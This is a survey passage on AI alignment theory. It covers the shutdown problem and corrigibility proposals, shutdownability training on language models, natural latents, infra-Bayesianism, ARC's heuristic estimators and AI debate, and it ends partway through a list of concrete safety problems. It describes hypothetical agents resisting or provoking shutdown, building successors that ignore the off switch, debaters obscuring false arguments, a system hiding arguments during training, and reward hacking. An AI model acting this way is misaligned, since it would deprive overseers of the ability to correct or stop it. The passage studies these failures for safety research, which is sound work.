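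Suppose the programmers give the agent a reward of 10 for shutting down. It gets 10 whatever they do, and disabling the button still yields only 9, so it complies. But the reward has to be exactly right. With a reward of 12, the agent would expect 10.6 from waiting and 11 from giving up 1 to cause its own shutdown, perhaps by alarming the programmers on purpose. The right reward also changes over time. If good luck raises the value of running to 50, a reward of 10 is too low, because waiting yields 38 and disabling the button yields 49.

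Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had proposed in 2010, recalculates the payment for every action. For an action *a*, the payment is

*f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]*

Here U_N is the agent's score on the normal goal, U_S is its score on the shutdown goal, and E is the average it expects. The first term makes up for what the agent loses by stopping, and the second cancels whatever it would have gained or lost under the shutdown goal. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent scored this way shuts down on command and will not accept even the smallest loss to change the chance that someone presses the button. They also proved that, until the button is pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press it.

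Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery respond to the button would lower the value of the project from 10 to 9.9. The programmers anticipated this and assigned a value of −1,000 to machinery that keeps running after a shutdown. But on shutdown the formula adds 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 to the agent's score, which cancels the penalty and leaves it with 10. Since 10 is more than 9.9, the agent builds machinery that doesn't respond to the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain from building unresponsive machinery and however severe the penalty, so the design fails the fourth requirement entirely.

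The design can also fail the third. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score given no press is 10, and the formula gives it 10 on shutdown as well. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people shut it down.

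Soares and colleagues thought that the coin problem might be fixed by a better theory of counterfactuals, which is itself one of the open problems in decision theory. They expected the building-site problem to be harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied the related danger that an agent might manipulate how it learns its values, and solved it for agents that assign probabilities to candidate goals. According to Soares and colleagues, his version of indifference avoids the building-site failure but leads the agent to take bad gambles. They concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

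### Deference from uncertainty

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell tried to get a robot to accept shutdown without compensating it with extra reward. The robot has the same goal as the human but is unsure what that goal is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

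Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which value is correct, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore defers to the human, who has information it lacks.

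This depends on the human being a good judge. If the human makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot gains nothing by it. A robot certain that its action is good will bypass any human who sometimes makes mistakes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Tobias Wängberg and four colleagues worked out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on only five statistics. They considered the original paper's assumptions unrealistic in most cases.

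Soares and colleagues had already explained why uncertainty might not be enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to discover what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the questions its programmers left open. Ryan Carey developed this objection into formal counterexamples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), named after the wider theory to which the game belongs. If the programmers wrongly specify which goals the robot should consider possible, the robot may learn nothing it considers relevant from a shutdown command, and so have no reason to obey. Carey also examined a simple form of utility indifference and found that the agent could still have a reason to avoid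 situations with a working button, or to turn itself into an agent without one.

### Proofs that assume obedient successors

Koen Holtman claimed a solution in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). He turned the five requirements into mathematical properties, added a sixth, and proved that an agent with an extra safety layer has all of them. The proof covers what he calls "non-hostile universes", so anyone who relies on it has to show that the real world is one.

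In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt proved that utility indifference produces a weak form of obedience, and benefits the user, if several conditions hold. One is that people can still shut everything down at the second step, including any agents built in the meantime, whatever the first agent did earlier. This is essentially the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues had proved eight years earlier that an indifferent agent will do nothing to secure it. The theorem therefore assumes that something else will. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

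### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for what the failed designs had in common. He considered an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists Thornley's six assumptions about this agent. Its preferences do not depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes it values equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about tampering with the button only for the results.

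Thornley proved that if such an agent prefers its prospects with the button unpressed to its prospects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers its prospects after a press, it will try to cause one. An agent that values the two exactly equally would do neither, but the smallest change in its prospects gives it a preference, as the payment of 10 did in the example.

The theorems in this area also assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposed dropping this assumption. A person can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. For example, someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music usually still can't after a tiny rise in doctors' pay, but if they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the rise would have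 made them prefer medicine. Thornley's agent would similarly have no preference between futures in which people shut it down at different times, but it would have preferences between futures in which they shut it down at the same time.

Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, an agent of this kind never accepts a loss to make one length more likely than another. Suppose disabling the button lowers the chance of a shutdown but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, disabling it would leave the agent with 9 instead of 10 if it kept running, and −1 instead of 0 if it stopped. The agent would be worse off in both cases, so it would leave the button alone.

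The proposal also suggests a way to train such agents. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and four colleagues tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier games, and each coin is worth less the more often the agent has already chosen that game length. Suppose games can be short or long and the agent has played two long ones. Under one setting that researchers later used, coins in a third long game earn 0.9 times their normal reward, while coins in a short game earn 1.11 times as much as normal. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen more often, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

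*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and to grids that the agents had not seen in training. The agents collected 74% of the value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for conventionally trained agents. They scored about 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of how randomly agents chose between lengths, while the conventional agents scored 0.

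The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two language models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one test question, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. The model can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but either draft would then score one point less. Interfering in this way raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it, while one of Thornley's agents would not. Training roughly halved the average probability of interfering on questions like this. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's was 0.42 before training and 0.23 afterwards.

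The models' training included no questions with uncertain shutdown times, which makes the result more impressive. However, under the theory the probability should be zero, and the models were only answering multiple-choice questions. The experiment can't show whether an agent capable of resisting shutdown would keep the trait.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would go badly, so an agent that gives some weight to human wishes may prefer to comply once asked. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up but drops it when told to. The comparison applies only if the agent cares enough about what people want. Cullen and colleagues intend the method as a safeguard for when an agent's goals turn out wrong, so the disagreement is largely about how wrong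 those goals could be.

He also argues that the training makes agents less useful. An agent that is neutral about length presses the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it would let the agent collect a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness therefore differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They have not yet tested how much this matters in realistic settings, but they expect the loss to be small there, because an agent can rarely choose its lifespan outright and would behave like a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die.

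### Correctability as the only goal, or the first of five

Soares and colleagues had noticed a tension between their last two requirements, since it isn't clear how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed removing this tension by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would do useful work only because the people in charge of it asked. Harms also argued that a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and correct its remaining flaws. He gave a tentative mathematical definition of corrigibility but did not prove that training would produce an agent with this goal.

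In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps the agent's normal goal but ranks it last. The agent has five separate scores, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on safety. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working, and tell the truth.

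This improves on the original game in one respect. Andrew Garber and colleagues had found in 2025 that when the human and the robot see different things, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait. Nayebi's agent waits regardless, because waiting scores higher than anything else it could do. But that makes the theorem less surprising, since Nayebi wrote into the score the deference that earlier researchers tried to derive.

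Nayebi's guarantee for longer interactions is much weaker. It requires each safety margin, roughly the amount by which a safety score outweighs what ranks below it, to exceed the most that the agent's future rewards could vary. The agent values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of its value now. Under the 2025 paper's conditions, the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, while future rewards could vary by more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. So γ must be below 1/9, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of a failure then grows more than ninefold with each step. After five steps, it is over 7,000 times the ratio of the underlying error to the safety margins, so the limit is informative only if the error is tiny.

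Nayebi also shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. But inspectors can efficiently check an agent over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is the ordinary machine-learning task of measuring the five scores accurately. This is a large task for a trained network, because developers can't write a regard for truth into its weights. He says that existing measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

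### What eleven years of work settled

Most of what researchers have settled about the shutdown problem is negative. Giving an agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not solve the problem, and neither does utility indifference in its 2015 form. Researchers also know exactly when a robot in the original off-switch game will defer to the human.

The requirement that successors obey the button has been the hardest to meet. Carey and Everitt assume it, and Nayebi stipulates that every agent the system creates inherits the same five scores. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem leaves successors out. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the method concedes that it does not guarantee obedient successors, because the agent would build other agents if that looked worthwhile for every possible length of its life. The defender argues that exact copies would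 share the agent's neutrality, that changing them would be difficult, and that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing. These are sensible reasons for hope, but they do not prove that successors would obey the button.

The problem has also changed. In 2015 researchers imagined programmers choosing an agent's utility function, but now they have to train the right preferences into a network. Cullen and colleagues list about eight approaches and count three that researchers have tested in experiments. Only research that involved no AI at all would rule out such tests. A newer difficulty is that people may misuse an agent that obeys. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, describes as unsolved the problem of designing an agent that accepts correction from legitimate authorities but refuses malicious instructions.

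Between thirty and forty people wrote the papers discussed here, and fewer than ten of them worked on more than one. Even if every author had worked full time for a year on each paper, the total would be under fifty researcher-years, and the real figure is probably much lower. There are other papers on the subject, but the effort has been small given that Soares and colleagues thought failing to solve the problem would justify abandoning a project.

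One problem can't show how fast a whole field progresses, and this one could suggest too short or too long a timeline for alignment. Soares and colleagues chose it as a small model of corrigibility, so if it is still unsolved after eleven years, the full problem may take much longer. But progress seems to have been slow partly because few people were working on it. The economist Robert Aumann published a theory of choice without complete preferences in 1962. Thornley needed no recent discovery to apply the idea to shutdown, so a larger field might have tried it years earlier.

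## Newer theoretical programmes, what they have proved and what remains

Some theorists thought MIRI's problems were important but badly posed, and started again with different mathematics. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made this complaint in *The Plan*, the 2021 essay that set out his own programme. One of his examples was trust in a successor, which MIRI had written about in terms of proof systems that prove things about other proof systems. He argued that someone who wanted to understand agents in general would instead treat an agent that copies itself as a simple model of evolution, then compare the model with living things.

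Wentworth's programme is one of four that have produced theorems since the 2014 agenda. The others are Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents, the Alignment Research Center's attempts to explain neural networks mathematically, and work on debate by theorists at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Natural latents

Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds that learn from the same world will end up with roughly the same concepts. *The Plan* (2023) asks which structures in an environment would become shared concepts, and how researchers could detect them inside a trained system. If the hypothesis is right, people could look inside an AI, find its concept of diamond or of human wishes, and make that the goal of its planning. This would solve the ontology identification problem on the 2014 list.

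A box of gas shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction. *The Plan* (2025) explains that only the volume of the box, the number of molecules and their total energy remain useful. A superintelligence would therefore have to summarise the gas with the same few numbers that a person uses.

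Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned the idea into theorems. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither piece tells you anything more about the other.
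- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either piece alone is enough to work out Λ, with at most ε bits of uncertainty left over. (One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.)

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If 700 of the first batch are heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. The bias satisfies mediation, because someone who already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. It also approximately satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points.

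The bias captures only what the two batches have in common. Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. The full record of the first batch trivially satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. Whether heads or tails came up more often is usually easy to recover from either batch, but it leaves out too much to explain why a batch with 900 heads tends to follow another with 900 and not one with 600.

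Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines any latent variable satisfying redundancy, because information that appears in both pieces of data must have come through whatever connects them. The theorem also holds approximately. If the two conditions hold with errors ε_med and ε_red, the first variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red of uncertainty about the second. For Carol's two batches of coin flips, they calculate that one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails won in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes Bob, who models such data with a large, complicated neural net. If his model's internal variables fully explain the connection between the batches, they leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether heads won.

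The converse has a short proof. Bob can use the record of either batch as his latent. If Alice wants her concept to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, she must be able to compute it from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. So only natural latents have this guarantee.

This is a real advance on ontology identification. But a natural latent does not always exist, and the theorem doesn't specify where in Bob's network Alice should look. *The Plan* lists other gaps. The theory identifies which information a high-level description must contain but not how a mind would represent it, and it explains little about the laws that connect high-level quantities. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a "foothold" and describe the search for the next one as wide open.

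Their attempts to use the theory have mostly failed. Wentworth and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, and *The Plan* (2022) reports that this basically did not work. A test on a small image network went better. In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell began building an image editor that would let a user change natural latents inside a network, for example to move one person's head. According to *The Plan* (2024), they spent three to four months on it, but it didn't work very well and they learned little from the failure. Several weeks on fluid mechanics produced nothing notable either.

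Wentworth, unusually, published a schedule. In *The Plan*, he expected AI to become dangerous in 10 to 15 years and gave himself better than even odds of solving alignment before then. He also expected the field to agree on its basic questions and tools within about five years, and hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022. A year later, he revealed that he had privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years, three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice.

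He missed the 2022 target, though at the end of that year he still thought progress was in line with the eight-year estimate or slightly ahead. The three years for theory ran out at the end of 2024 with the core unfinished. By then he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and *The Plan* put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track, but he also said that two people had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020. These judgements are compatible, and together they suggest that a researcher's early sense of being on schedule is poor evidence of how much work remains.

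Critics doubt that the theory is as close to the core of the problem as its authors believe. The reviewers in *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* were unsure whether the agenda had come much closer to major empirical tests in two years. In the comments on *The Plan*, one reader objects that "love" and "humour" may be natural concepts for a human brain but not for an AI. Another thinks that at least 10,000 existing contributions to the understanding of concepts are similarly important, and that most of the work is still to come.

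The second critic also doubts that anyone could redirect an AI by editing one concept, since a person's values seem to be spread messily across the whole mind. The critic doubts, for example, that a small edit could make somebody devote their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis. A defender replies that people can plan for goals they don't hold almost as well as for their own, so planning must be fairly easy to redirect to other goals. Nobody has shown which view is right about a superhuman AI, and the theorems about natural latents don't address this question.

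### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy published her agenda in 2018. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn, with proofs of how well they will do. Researchers could then use the theory to state alignment as a precise property and prove that some algorithm has it. Standard learning theory can prove how well a learner will do, but usually only if the true description of the environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A real agent can't meet this condition, because the world is bigger than the agent and contains it.

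Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, deals with this by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every event. An infra-Bayesian one is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, and the agent assumes only that the truth lies somewhere in the set. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

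*maximise over π the minimum, over all μ in C, of E_μ[U | π]*

Here C is the credal set, μ is one of the distributions in it, and U is the agent's score. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and another with a probability between 0.45 and 0.5. The probabilities can shift from one play to the next for reasons too complicated to model. An agent that averages each range will prefer the first machine, because its average is 0.5 and the second's is 0.475. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.4 and 0.45, and picks the second machine. It has to know the ranges, but it doesn't need to know why the probabilities shift within them.

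Learning theorists measure success by regret, the total reward an agent loses by having to learn the best choice instead of knowing it from the start. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy analysed an agent that repeatedly chooses between options like the slot machines, each with its own unknown credal set. She gave an algorithm and proved that in many natural cases its regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. She also proved lower bounds showing that the quantities in her regret formula are in some sense necessary.

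In one special case, her bound on regret is roughly D²√N, where N is the number of rounds and D is the dimension of the problem. Other researchers had already proved a bound of D√N for that case. With D = 10 and a million rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, her bound on average regret is 0.1 per round, while the older one is 0.01. More general theorems like hers often give weaker bounds in special cases.

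Kosoy wrote that her work was only a start, and listed its gaps. She did not know when a computer could run such an algorithm efficiently, and her theorem covered isolated choices but not reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Within a year, she and Appel addressed the second gap in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which covers a much wider class of problems, including a simple form of reinforcement learning, but does not address efficiency. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) studies efficiency for isolated choices, the original setting.

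*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims a practical advantage, which one would expect because these agents optimise worst-case robustness. That advantage doesn't show that they would match ordinary systems on ordinary tasks, which developers would want to know before adopting them.

The most ambitious part of the agenda, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is also the least finished. Kosoy proposed it in 2021 as a theory of naturalized induction, the problem of modelling a world that contains the agent. It describes the world partly by which computations are running in it. An AI could in principle use this to identify its user as one of those computations, infer what the user wants, and pursue that. But Kosoy pointed out that such an agent can never count running an extra computation as bad, which makes it hard to express a wish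 that a suffering mind not exist.

The group probably has fewer than ten people, and Kosoy wrote the 2024 paper alone. She appears never to have published a schedule. She proved the first regret bounds for credal sets six years after the agenda and extended them to reinforcement learning about a year later.

### From eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2021. Its first major report posed a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) explains it with a model that predicts security-camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though it represents the burglary internally. The problem is how developers can train the model to report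 the burglary in such cases.

The obvious method, training the model on questions that people can answer, would give perfect scores to two different strategies. The model could report what it knows, or it could say what a person watching the footage would believe. These strategies give different answers only when the person is fooled, and developers have no correct answers to train on in those cases. In early 2022 ARC ran a contest for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but found no method that would work in the worst case. *My Trip* says the problem made sense philosophically but describes trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

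ARC then moved to the more basic question of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A full proof about a large network is impractically long, while testing only covers the inputs somebody tries. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explores a middle ground, the heuristic estimator. This is an algorithm G that takes a quantity Y and some arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). It treats two things as independent until one of the arguments gives a reason not to.

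Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if two of its components misfire on the same input, and each misfires once in a thousand inputs. If the misfires are independent, the catastrophe happens once in a million inputs. A developer would need around 100 million test inputs to measure that rate directly to within about 10%, but only about 100,000 to measure each component's rate separately. If someone then points out that the same unusual phrase makes both components misfire, the estimate must rise, possibly to one in a thousand. A good estimator would make that correction automatically, without needing an example of the catastrophe.

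The 2022 paper called for any estimator that met its list of requirements, and for a formal version of as many intuitively valid heuristic arguments as possible. The requirements were still unsettled in 2024, when *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It also found barriers to building accurate estimators for two test problems.

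The plan also needs explanations to exist. In 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, stated this as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. A random reversible circuit that scrambles strings of 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. By chance, about one in a thousand of these inputs should give an output that also ends in ten zeros, which makes roughly a thousand in total. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectured that every circuit with this coincidence has a reasonably short explanation for it that a single fast algorithm can check, and that for 99% of random circuits the algorithm would accept no explanation. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave in striking ways for reasons that nobody can verify.

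ARC now organises its research around the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes this as a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Researchers can test this by running both methods and comparing the errors. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain problems, and *Competing with sampling* mentions success with random networks and trained networks of two layers. ARC and the company AIcrowd are running a contest for outsiders to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks. One ARC researcher wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest since they first worked there in 2022.

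These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and a random network has learned nothing. The explanations also need not be comprehensible to people. ARC accepts that one may be as large as the network, because an algorithm will read it. A harder problem is that much of a network's information about the world consists of facts absorbed from data, such as who held some office in some year, and no structural reason explains why the weights encode them. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that training already solves a similar problem, since it somehow results in some facts being memorised and others compressed into a theory. A critic of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted ARC to test more modest assumptions and stop aiming at a universal theory. ARC's side called this probably the best critique it had read.

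*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of the field, estimates the effort at one to ten full-time equivalents. ARC doesn't seem to have set a date for a solution. The only period its returning executive director mentions in *Returning to ARC* is six months of concentrated work on the agenda, with rapid growth likely. ARC has restated its central problem at least twice in under five years. Each version has been easier to test than the last, which is some progress, but researchers can't yet use any of them to make a model report the burglary.

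### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise an AI whose work they can't check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose system A claims that a program of 100,000 lines contains no sabotage. It divides the program into ten equal parts and claims that each is clean. System B picks the part it thinks is sabotaged, A divides that part into ten, and they repeat this until, after five rounds, the judge has only one line to read. If the program is sabotaged, at least one part is sabotaged at every stage, so B will win if it can find that part each time. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve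 with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. With a single adviser who supplies a written proof, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

Perfect debaters don't exist, so researchers have since studied how much computation an honest debater needs. Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2024 that, for problems people could solve by a long but manageable process, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that, under their guarantee, an honest prover convinces the judge whatever the opponent does, and an honest opponent stops any false claim whatever the prover does.

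In 2020, Beth Barnes described a weakness that experiments with human debaters had exposed. A dishonest debater can break an argument into steps so obscure that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one, even though they know the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three theorists, changes the rules to deal with this. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

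Suppose Alice makes a false argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob can challenge it without finding the false step. If he gives each step a 99.9% probability of being right and treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice then has to identify a specific probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest Alice. If the true probability of each step is 99.99%, her argument is 90% likely to be sound, but Bob's figures are off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so she may be unable to show that he is wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Without this assumption, an honest Bob can still defeat any incorrect argument, but some correct arguments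 will fail too. Nobody knows how many of the arguments people would need for alignment are stable.

Two papers from this autumn point to another limit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* extends an impossibility result to debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power. The result concerns whether a prover can convince the judge that it has a valid solution without revealing it. A judge who wants assurance about a dangerous design may therefore have to see it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who argue honestly and keep to the task can still disclose things they shouldn't through the transcript.

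Very few people have developed the core theory, and the same three proved both of the main theorems after 2018, but more are now joining. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the institute's Alignment Project, which started in 2025, as one of the first large-scale efforts to fund alignment research. The theorists don't appear to have published a schedule. Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, has left to co-found a non-profit called Resolution. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he told Reed (2026) that the aim is not necessarily a complete proof of safety. He would also value a result showing that one family of training methods fails, because companies could stop relying on those methods and governments would have a reason to slow down.

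### The end of the unaided record

People seem to have produced most of these results without help from AI. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, credit no AI system with any part of their proofs. This is no longer a safe assumption for results from 2026. Irving told Reed that theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. Resolution plans to combine mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with a good deal of this automation. Transformer reports that models can already write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results with some human supervision.

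A theorem from late 2026 can't show what people could do under a ban on AI assistance unless the researchers say how they worked. The usable record for these programmes runs from about 2018 to 2025, seven years of work by perhaps twenty people at a time. Wentworth expects help from AI to matter less than this cutoff suggests. In *The Plan* he argues that even if researchers hand work to AI, their own understanding will limit them, because they have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. If he is right, a ban would hinder theorists less than people who run experiments.

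### What success would contribute to lifting a ban

None of the programmes directly aims at a lifting condition. The table lists what each would give researchers if it met its own goals.

| Programme | What researchers would gain | Where it would help | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | A way to identify human concepts inside an AI | The measurements that *A Narrow Path* calls for | A way to make the AI pursue a concept, and agreement on which one |
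| Learning-theoretic agenda | An agent design with proven limits on how badly it performs | Trusted methods, as in MIRI's draft | A version that is fast enough to compete with trained networks |
| Heuristic arguments | An estimate of how often a particular network would cause a catastrophe | The safety argument behind the Statement's scientific consensus | A definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply, and realistic inputs |
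| Debate | A way to supervise work that people can't check | Trusted methods, used at each step of a monitored project | Evidence that training produces honest debaters who stay honest |

ARC's programme comes closest to what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, because its result would concern a particular system rather than agents in general. Outsiders could also check part of it by comparing its estimates with test results for common failures before trusting the estimates for failures too rare to observe. Debate needs capable AI debaters, so if a government banned all AI assistance, researchers could prove that debate works but not use it to check anything.

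The programmes complement each other to some extent. Wentworth noted in *The Plan* that by early 2022 he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem about concepts from different starting points. He took this as a sign that a shared theory was forming. He may have been right, but two years later he no longer expected one soon.

### From the theorem to the trained network

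Each of these theorems has the form "if a system has these properties, then it will behave in this way". To apply one to a trained network, researchers must show that the network has those properties, and for each programme this is still largely undone.

Alice's guarantee in the natural latents theorem holds only if Bob's internal variables account for everything that connects the two pieces of the world. Nobody knows which numbers inside a language model, if any, meet this condition. Kosoy's bounds apply to an agent that runs her algorithm, but a trained network runs whatever algorithm training found, and it may do well on every test without any bound on its regret. ARC's approach avoids part of this difficulty by starting from the actual weights, but its methods don't yet work on networks large enough to be useful.

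The theorems about debate describe the best strategies, but training may not find them. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety argument based on debate and spelled out the assumptions it needs beyond the theorems. Developers would have to show that the system had become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, and that the system would stay honest once in use. They would also have to limit it to work where occasional errors are tolerable. Theorems about winning strategies can't rule out that a system would try to avoid being changed by deliberately not using certain arguments during training, so that training never rewarded them.

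Irving gave Reed an example of how training can go wrong in a new setting. In about 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to make racist remarks. His team then trained it on some poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it was willing to write horribly racist poems. The team could see the problem and change the training, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

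Theorists can narrow the gap by proving theorems about training, and ARC's work on trained two-layer networks is a small start. But somebody has to examine a particular network to find out whether it meets a theorem's conditions, and a ban on AI would forbid that.

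## Experiments on trained models since 2016, and what a ban would leave possible

Experimenters have a problem list of their own, two years younger than MIRI's agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose five problems that they thought were ready for experiments, and illustrated them with a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
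- Reward hacking: it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
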